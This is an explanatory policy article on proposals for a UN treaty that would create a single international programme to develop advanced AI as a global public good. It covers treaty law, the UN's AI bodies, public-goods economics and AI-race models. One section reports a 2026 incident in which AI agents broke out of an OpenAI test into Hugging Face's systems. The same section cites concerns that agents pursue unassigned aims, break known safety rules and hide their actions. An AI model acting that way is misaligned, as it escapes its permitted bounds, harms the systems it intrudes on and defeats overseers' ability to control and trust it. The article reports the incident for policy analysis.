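# A United Nations treaty for a single international programme to develop advanced AI as a global public good

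## What kind of treaty is proposed, and where did the idea come from?

A treaty for a single international AI programme would commit states to develop the most advanced AI in one institution that they jointly control, and to stop developing it anywhere else. Researchers, investors and campaigners have proposed versions of the idea since 2023 in essays, research papers and unofficial drafts, but governments have not begun to negotiate such a treaty. In this debate, "advanced AI" roughly means AI at least as capable as the leading systems of the day, including systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, though definitions of both terms vary.

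The proposed treaty has three defining features. It is open to every state, including those with no AI industry and those on bad terms with the leading AI powers. It allows only one programme to develop advanced AI, so the parties accept a moratorium, or binding halt, on such development outside it. And it shares the benefits with everyone, including people in countries that contributed no money, chips or researchers. Supporters express this last feature by calling advanced AI a global public good. That does not settle whether AI meets economists' stricter definition of the term, which is a good that benefits people in all countries, that anyone can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using.

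People most often overlook the programme's exclusive right to develop advanced AI, because quite different schemes are also called an "AI treaty" or "CERN for AI". For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which companies would continue to build AI, subject to inspection. Above a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP), a developer would have to undergo audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable, but it would not run projects itself.

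A shared laboratory without exclusive rights works in almost the opposite way, because it adds a competitor without requiring anyone else to stop. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for a large European project that would serve society instead of shareholders. The project's backers want it to diversify the field and perhaps give the EU a last chance to catch up with American and Chinese developers.

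*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes only a ban, which would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe AI. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. The halt would last until development can go ahead without the catastrophic risks, so a single international programme could take up the work after the ban.

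Many drafts combine these types by setting different rules for different amounts of compute. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that some set a single compute threshold, above which developers face requirements. Others add a higher threshold, above which only a central international institution may train models, and a few add a limit that nobody may exceed. A draft is closer to a single programme if it reserves a tier for the international institution, and closer still if that tier starts at a low level of compute.

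### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Treaty law rests on consent, which is awkward for a plan that needs everyone capable of building advanced AI to stay inside it.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the usual steps for making a treaty. Government delegates negotiate a text and adopt it, normally by a two-thirds vote at a large conference. Governments then sign it. Signing a multilateral treaty usually expresses only an intention to join it, although a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state accepts the treaty as binding when it ratifies it, sometimes years later, after its domestic approval procedure. In the United States, the president needs the agreement of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force, usually once a set number of states, or certain named ones, have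 ratified it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it.

The treaty would bind only the states that join it. If 190 of the UN's 193 members accepted a moratorium, the other three could keep training any AI system without breaking it. Drafters can set a low threshold for entry into force, which starts the treaty early but leaves some states outside. Or they can require the leading AI powers to join before it takes effect, which lets any one of them delay it for everyone. Some authors prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on aims, principles and institutions, and leave the detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

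### What "UN-based" can mean

Arrangements described as "UN-based" differ widely in how much say they give the UN. In those that give it the least, states negotiate a treaty at a conference that the UN organises and staffs, perhaps working from a UN draft, and the resulting institution then runs independently. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many of these proposals cite, began this way. European governments negotiated its convention under UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and a council of member states has governed it ever since.

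States could also make the programme a UN specialised agency, or hand it to an existing one. Agencies such as the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have their own founding treaties, members and budgets, and a formal agreement links each to the UN. An agency's own governing bodies make its decisions, so the General Assembly would have influence over the programme without running it.

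Alternatively, the programme could answer directly to one of the UN's main political organs. The choice of organ matters because every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, while five of the Security Council's fifteen members are permanent and hold a veto. Those five include the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often cited as a model in writing on AI governance, falls between these arrangements. It is autonomous but reports every year to the Assembly and can refer breaches of nuclear safeguards to the Council.

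The Council can take decisions that bind all UN members, but the Assembly's resolutions generally do not bind states, however large the majority, so the Assembly cannot impose a moratorium by vote. The main exceptions concern the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget. The Assembly can convene a treaty conference, set up an advisory body, or adopt a finished text and invite states to sign it.

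### From "CERN for AI" to a treaty

The idea began as a way to expand AI research and only later became a way to restrain it. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied European governments after the Second World War for a joint laboratory that would help rebuild European science, and CERN was founded in 1954. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a comparable international effort on AI. The aim was still to expand research in April 2023, when Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, interviewed the founder of the organisation that built the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The founder wanted the world's governments to finance and build an AI supercomputer, and he opposed slowing down. He argued that models would become more powerful anyway, so citizens, researchers and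 companies should have the means to keep pace.

That same month Ian Hogarth used the CERN comparison for the opposite purpose in his *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). Hogarth had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups and held a small stake in the developer Anthropic. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. In his thought experiment, the Island, experts trying to build such systems would work in one highly secure facility, physically cut off from outside networks, and all other attempts would be illegal. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only once it was provably safe. Narrower AI would be regulated separately, more like new drugs. He cited CERN as a precedent in which governments had taken the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research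 and put an intergovernmental organisation in charge.

CERN shows that states can jointly pay for and run an expensive laboratory for some seventy years, but it is not a precedent for an exclusive programme. Other countries have built particle accelerators all along, and no treaty forbids them to. The precedent for exclusivity comes from nuclear history, above all the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous atomic activities under international ownership. Hogarth's sketch of the Island supplied the idea of an exclusive programme, but it has no membership rules, voting or division of the proceeds. The treaty and the sharing of benefits came from others.

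Later in 2023, campaigners asked for a treaty outright in the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*. The letter called on governments to agree on limits to the compute that anyone may use to train a model, with a procedure to lower the limits over time. Programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. The letter also called for a "CERN for AI Safety", where countries would pool expertise and work on safe development, and an international commission to monitor compliance. States and companies would get access to safe models through APIs, which let outsiders send a model questions without holding a copy of it, and would then have less reason to race for models of their own. The letter doesn't give the joint laboratory an exclusive right to develop advanced AI, so its proposal is closer to a compute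 cap with a laboratory added than to a single international programme.

The draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), from 2023, would set up a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues, who attribute the draft to Tolga Bilge. The laboratory would also research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The draft would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is two and a half times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Joint development under TAISC is therefore more cautious than the phrase suggests, because the laboratory could study and improve models of roughly the size that led the field in 2023 but could not keep scaling them up in the hope of reaching AGI.

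Fuller designs followed, starting in October 2023 with *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published that November, sets out a moratorium in treaty language that borrows from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and from TAISC. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, published its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* in 2024. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* still uses the older name, "CERN for AI", but for a merger of the leading AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project, whereas in 2023 the phrase suggested an extra supercomputer.

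Not all of the idea's originators still emphasise the joint programme. Andrea Miotti helped to write both MAGIC and the compute-cap treaty. By September 2026, Miotti was urging governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide, starting with bilateral agreements (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

### What the UN has built so far

None of these drafts came from the UN. It has set up its own AI bodies, all of them for study and discussion. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. *The UN unveils plan for AI*, an article from GZERO Media, whose founder Ian Bremmer was the body's rapporteur, lists the report's seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network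 of centres offering expertise and computing, a fund for countries that cannot pay for AI themselves, a common framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The fund and the centres would widen access to AI somewhat, but none of the recommendations would have the UN develop the most advanced models or license their developers.

Later in 2024, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to closer cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly carried out two of the advisers' recommendations when it adopted a resolution by consensus creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

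The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes its mandate as writing annual reports and shorter briefs that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", meaning that they present evidence without telling governments what to do about it. The UN does not review or approve the findings. The Panel covers only non-military AI. A moratorium could hardly have the same limit, since armed forces can also train advanced models. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and other participants exchange views and try to build consensus. It cannot impose rules on states or developers.

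Both bodies produced their first results in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the Panel found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and that companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A joint programme that wanted to start at the frontier would therefore need to get a large part of its machines and staff from these two countries.

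The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. The attendance shows that the UN can bring most countries together, but Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that he expects no material change at the UN in the short term. States could give the two bodies more power only at a review in 2027 or 2028, he said, although any member may bring a new resolution to the Assembly before then.

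By November 2026 the previous year's consensus had gone. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The Russian outlet 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and puts the full Assembly's final vote in December. Russia's sponsorship of the draft may explain some of the opposition, but judging by its title, the text only supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, and a treaty for a joint programme would require much more.

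### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A large group of agents took part, and the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to the incident. The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel's graver concern was that current training methods can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they are aware of and hide what they have done. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is traditionally the UN's business,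 though it did not predict a severe loss of human control. On the day the brief appeared, 21 September, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty countries and the European Union endorsed it, and they want UN members to explore a new international institution, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged UN members to cooperate on safety standards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Hogarth had guessed in 2023 that governments would recognise the danger only after a catastrophe. The break-in was much less serious than that, and so far it has led to calls for common standards and a possible new institution, but no government has proposed building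 advanced AI jointly.

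## In what sense could advanced AI be a global public good?

Advanced AI is mostly not a public good in the economic sense, because the owner of a model can stop other people from using it. Published safety research is a public good, and so is the absence of a global AI catastrophe. The usual economic case for funding something jointly is that nobody will pay for enough of it alone. That case is weak for the programme the treaty proposes, because companies already build and sell advanced AI.

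### The economist's test

The modern theory of public goods began with Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 distinguished private goods, such as a loaf of bread, from goods that many people can consume at once, which economists call non-rival. Textbooks, largely following Richard Musgrave, also require a public good to be non-excludable. A lighthouse meets both conditions because a ship that steers by it leaves just as much light for others, and the keeper cannot hide the light from ships that haven't paid.

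These two conditions give four types of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Oxford with co-authors in China and elsewhere, gives international examples of each. An oil reserve that straddles a border is a private good, because its owners can keep others out and every barrel they pump leaves less in the ground. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can add subscribers with little loss to existing ones but can lock out anyone who doesn't pay. Ocean fish are what economists usually call a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep boats away and each catch leaves fewer fish. A stable climate is a global public good.

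Some global public goods are human-made. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, a chapter from a volume that the economist Inge Kaul co-edited, gives the example of civil aviation. Aircraft can cross the world quickly and safely only because countries have harmonised their national services.

People who can enjoy a good without paying for it are tempted to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. A state can tax its people to pay for such a good. As the economist Scott Barrett points out in the first chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), there is no world government to do the same. Countries therefore have to supply global public goods voluntarily.

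Barrett also gives an example of a good that is open to everyone because of law. States may well have the technical means to keep boats out of a fishery on the high seas, but international law doesn't permit it. A treaty could make advanced AI public in the same sense. The owners of a model will always be able to exclude people, so the treaty would have to forbid this.

### Five parts of AI, tested separately

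"Advanced AI" covers too many things for a single verdict. The table takes five of them in turn.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut people out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No. A copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. | Yes, while they are secret. No, once copies circulate. | Club good, but a public good after release or theft |
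| Paid access to a model | A little. Each answer occupies chips, which matters when demand is high. | Yes, by price, by password or by blocking a country. | Club good |
| Compute | Yes. A chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. | Yes. The owner decides who uses it, and governments can ban exports. | Private good |
| Published safety research | No. Any number of people can use the same finding. | No, although readers need skill and machines to apply it. | Public good |
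| Absence of a global AI catastrophe | No. One country's safety doesn't use up another's. | No. Nobody can prevent a global catastrophe for some countries only. | Global public good |

Model weights are unusual because publishing them permanently changes what type of good they are. Once the developer releases them or a thief posts them online, the developer cannot take them back.

For governments, even the non-rivalry of weights is doubtful. Two countries can run the same model without slowing each other down, but if one wanted the model for a military or commercial lead, the model loses much of its value to that country once the other has a copy. Blomquist and colleagues see this problem in safety tools that also make AI more capable. Competing states may want to keep such tools to themselves, even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

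The same paper classes compute, research funding and specialist staff as rival and excludable, and distinguishes safety itself from these means of producing it. A treaty could therefore aim for a true public good and still involve hard bargaining over chips and researchers, which are private goods.

Some writers call AI itself a global public good because better problem-solving in medicine or climate policy could help everyone. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that this fits how governments behave. They note that the United States moved in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad, which could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

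### Who has to take part

How many countries must contribute to a public good depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the contributions of the n members of a community, and X is the amount of the good that everybody gets, the rules are:

- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions
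- best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

Barrett later added mutual restraint, where countries contribute by not doing something. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reprints his classification and applies it to superintelligence, assuming that governments rather than companies lead its development.

Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the total-effort rule, since a tonne less from any country counts the same. Blomquist and colleagues say the same rule applies to shared standards for assessing AI safety. The more countries that adopt them the better, and the absence of one small country does little harm unless developers move there to escape the rules. Barrett describes a similar problem in pollution control, where countries that cut their emissions raise their own industry's costs, which makes polluting elsewhere more profitable.

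A breakthrough follows the best-shot rule. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for use in the United States, and health workers now give them to children around the world. Grace applies the rule to the technical problems of making superintelligence safe, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. One able country, company or consortium could solve such a problem for everybody without the others' help, provided that it shared the answer.

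Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods even more than ordinary public goods, presumably because everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Barrett is less worried about goods whose benefit to a single country exceeds their cost. Such a good will probably be supplied, perhaps at that country's sole expense. If no country's benefit exceeds the cost but all the countries' benefits together do, they have to pool their money. Barrett gives CERN as an example of pooling.

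This makes CERN a poorer precedent for advanced AI than the slogan "CERN for AI" suggests. On Barrett's account, CERN's members jointly built something that would not have been worth the cost to any of them alone, whereas companies already finance the most capable AI models because they can charge for access. CERN would be a closer precedent if the next generation of models cost more than any one company or government was willing to spend.

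A better economic argument for a joint programme is that whoever pays for research chooses the problems. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of global research funds went to the nine tenths of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. A joint programme could use its models on problems whose victims cannot pay. But governments might get the same result without owning a laboratory if they subsidised the use of advanced AI to make vaccines and green technologies, as CIGI suggests.

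Disease eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link good, because a single country that still has the disease can undo everyone else's work. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world some $1.35 billion a year (in 1967 dollars), according to Barrett. Yet it nearly failed, because some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease and rich ones gave little beyond their compulsory contributions. Hirshleifer expected free-riding to do less damage to weakest-link goods, since no member can rely on others to make up for its own neglect, but that incentive does little when the weakest member can't afford its part.

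Barrett's classification puts securing nuclear materials in this group, and securing copies of dangerous model weights looks very similar. Every holder must guard its copy, because a single theft would defeat the precautions of all the others. Blomquist and colleagues would also include basic safety and monitoring wherever AI is developed or deployed, which means almost every country. This part of a treaty would need close to universal membership, and funding for members that cannot meet the standard on their own.

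A moratorium is a case of mutual restraint, like the non-use of nuclear weapons. Each state may prefer to carry on while the others stop, so Barrett rates enforcement as difficult. Every state that could break the moratorium has to accept it. A country with no large data centres can't break it, so its signature may add legitimacy but no restraint. However, more states are likely to become able to break it as developers learn to train models with less compute, and some developers may move to countries that stayed out.

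Grace also thinks that once superintelligence exists, whoever controls it must not keep the benefits for one country or for the government's political allies. Grace hopes for a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons, perhaps helped by a treaty among the countries able to build such systems, which would be a much smaller group than the UN.

Barrett gives another reason to prefer small numbers. When two countries share a public good, each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. As more countries join, carrying out the threat hurts the punishers more, so a defector may go unpunished. AI complicates even the two-country case, because a government that believes a race could end in catastrophe has little to gain by rejoining it to punish a defector, and the defector will know this.

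### What scientists and UN bodies mean by the phrase

In discussions around the United Nations, "global public good" often has little to do with rivalry or exclusion. In September 2024, after a high-level UN meeting in New York, 21 AI researchers and policy experts signed the Manhattan Declaration, according to Mila (2024), the Quebec AI institute. The third of the ten points in *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". Under it, the signatories reaffirm their commitment to AI that benefits humanity and ask that its design and use respect human rights, privacy and fairness. The signatories include a senior Google executive and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and nothing in the text would stop either company from charging for its models or keeping their weights secret.

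UN usage of the phrase varies. The World Health Organization's definition, which Ress (2013) quotes in *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*, includes both of the economists' conditions. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI used the phrase for pooled scientific knowledge, which meets both conditions. But in its introduction to Barrett's chapter and its companions, the secretariat of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods described global public goods more loosely as issues that the international community considers important and that countries mostly can't deal with adequately on their own. That description easily covers advanced AI, but it also covers almost everything else on the UN's agenda.

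Anomaly (2009) objects to this kind of stretching in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, where Barrett counts the protection of human rights and bans on cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly argues that the concept is appealing because it applies to results that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and that economists should not extend it to whatever a particular moral theory recommends. The absence of a global catastrophe clearly passes this test, but superintelligence does not, because some of the people who have thought hardest about it want governments to ban it.

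Blomquist and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they apply the term to AI safety, as a group of Chinese and Western scientists had done in a statement from Venice in September 2024. They argue mainly that a company spends too little on making its model safer because it pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Governments have a similar reason to underspend, particularly if they fear that a rival will spend the same money on more powerful AI.

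The paper recommends no particular policy, and it sees dangers in the label "global public good". If safety is everybody's duty, the few companies and states that build the leading systems may find it easier to avoid their own responsibility. Poorer countries may see safety rules as a brake on their development, much as they feared that emission limits would slow their industrialisation.

Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox" that complicates the free sharing of safety research. Developers can share incident-response plans, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms without making anyone's AI much more capable. Research on alignment or reliability is harder to separate from capabilities research, because a system that follows instructions better is often more useful and more powerful. Publishing all of it would add to the world's safety knowledge but also spread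 the capabilities that make a catastrophe more likely. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, either of which would turn part of safety research into a club good. The paradox somewhat strengthens the case for a single programme, which could keep the inseparable research confidential and publish the rest.

### Common heritage of mankind

A global public good is different from the "common heritage of mankind", a legal status that states confer by treaty. This status bars states and companies from claiming a thing as their own. The Moon Agreement of 1979 gives it to the Moon and its natural resources, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 gives it to the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The status does not depend on whether something is a public good in the economic sense. Ore on the deep seabed is part of the common heritage even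 though it is rival, while Pythagoras's theorem is a pure public good without that legal status.

Common heritage status has mainly covered places outside any state's territory. Model weights sit on machines inside a state and usually belong to a company, so a treaty that declared all advanced AI to be common heritage would take property from its present owners. It would be much easier to give the status only to models that the joint programme creates. The human genome is a closer parallel to AI because it is a kind of information and exists inside every country. A 1997 UNESCO declaration, which does not bind states, calls the genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense".

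Common heritage doesn't require openness either. The programme could hold its weights on behalf of humanity and still refuse to give anyone a copy.

### Public benefits from secret weights

If advanced AI is as dangerous as the treaty's supporters believe, making it non-excludable seems like something they should strongly oppose. If weights that could help someone engineer a pandemic virus were released to everyone, terrorists would get them too, and amending the treaty later could not undo the release.

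The usual reply is that everyone can share the benefits even if the weights stay secret. CIGI's proposed framework convention would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international laboratory, while separate protocols could widen access to safe AI tools, apply AI to global public goods and share the income it generates. Smallpox shows that such a combination is possible. Everyone benefits from its eradication, although the last known stocks of the virus are locked in two laboratories, in the United States and Russia.

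This reply largely answers the objection, but the AI itself would still be a club good, run for a public purpose. How public the benefits are would then depend on their form. Once the programme has published a vaccine design, nobody can withdraw it. Access to a model over the internet is less secure, because whoever runs the programme could cut a country off or raise the price. If the benefits came as money, which is a private good, states would have to agree on how to divide it.

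Some of what a model produces would also be as dangerous as the weights. The programme could publish a new vaccine, but not the design of a more infectious virus that its researchers found while developing the vaccine. Someone would have to decide whether to share each result with the rest of the world.

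## Why have one programme for the world instead of several?

Companies already fund the development of advanced AI, so the case for a single programme is mostly about safety and power. Supporters claim that competing developers cut back on safety to win and that each additional developer adds a chance of disaster. A developer without rivals could slow down when its AI became dangerous, and fewer copies of the model weights would be easier to guard. If many states controlled the programme together, no single state could use it to dominate the rest. The claim that competition reduces safety has the most theory behind it, but it supports any measure that ends the race, not only a merger into one programme.

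### Why rivals might cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

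Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to a maximum µ, which determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That hardly helps if µ is 100, but it is enough to beat any fully careful rival if µ is 0.1.

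Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

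s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if skill matters enough. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
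|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The choice of µ is arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely throughout the table. Less obviously, so does having some information rather than none, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win. When every team has full information, the leader's level of safety is limited by its lead over the runner-up (s = Δ/e, where Δ is the lead).

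Extra teams can slightly reduce the risk in one situation, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

In most situations, though, fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, so a single programme would help on both counts. Their result about information is a problem for a treaty, because inspections would show each state how close the others are to building advanced AI, and if the treaty later collapsed, the states would race with that knowledge.

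The model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, so a team without rivals would run no risk. It leaves out negotiation, theft between teams, regulators and everyone outside the race. It also assumes that a disaster affects all the teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Later models change some of these assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose between safe and unsafe work in every round of a long race, and a team that takes risks loses all its gains if there is a disaster. Researchers have also begun to test such races in experiments, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title gives its main finding.

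Some people who agree that racing to build advanced AI is dangerous deny that it benefits the states that do it. If they are right, states have selfish reasons to hold back and may not need to merge their projects to do so. Advocates of racing see something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racers may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too.

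### Would a common speed limit do as well?

Rivals could also keep separate laboratories and accept a common limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what such a limit could achieve. In the model, each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also makes a catastrophe more likely. The catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, but each lab counts only its own share of the loss. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

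| Arrangement | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 | 81% |
| Common limit that delays AI by 12 months at most | 30 | 47% |
| Common limit with no cap on the delay | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75 per cent as the top of the range. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than any single number. The labs in the last row are still separate companies, so in this model nearly all of the benefit comes from the limit and can be had without merging the labs.

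A limit on speed has to bind every lab. If one lab slows down alone, the industry gets only part of the benefit, and a lab that had promised to slow down would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race. When every lab raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs also race faster, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent.

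Defenders of a merger can reply that a speed limit on AI development would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to check how each lab divides its compute between research and other work. Teams in a single programme would have much less reason to hide this from each other, but states would still have to check that nobody was developing advanced AI outside the programme.

A sole developer would not necessarily use its freedom to slow down. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that merging the American and allied projects might even make the United States less likely to pause. If the government had created the merged project to beat China, slowing down would be politically harder, even with a bigger lead. A world programme would mostly avoid this problem, but only if China joined.

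Delay also helps only if researchers learn how to make AI safer in the meantime, as they do month by month in Gan's model. Without that learning, each extra month would only prolong the danger from AI already in use, and even the common rule would not slow development.

### One developer or five

The claim that each extra developer adds risk is a matter of probability. Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and so a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. If five such developers work independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

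1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.23

This argument differs from the one about racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions, and the main version of Gan's model divides a fixed amount of risk among the labs, so in both models extra developers are dangerous because they make the others hurry. Racing can add to the risk from having more developers. If competition doubled each developer's risk to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of five developers would cause a catastrophe would be 41 per cent.

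The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the developers' risks are independent. Companies that train their systems in similar ways probably share flaws. If one shared flaw accounted for the whole 5 per cent, either all five developers would fail or none would, so the risk would be 5 per cent with five developers or with one. If the shared flaw accounted for half of each developer's risk, the combined risk for five developers would be about 14 per cent. In either case, a merger would prevent much less risk than the original calculation suggests.

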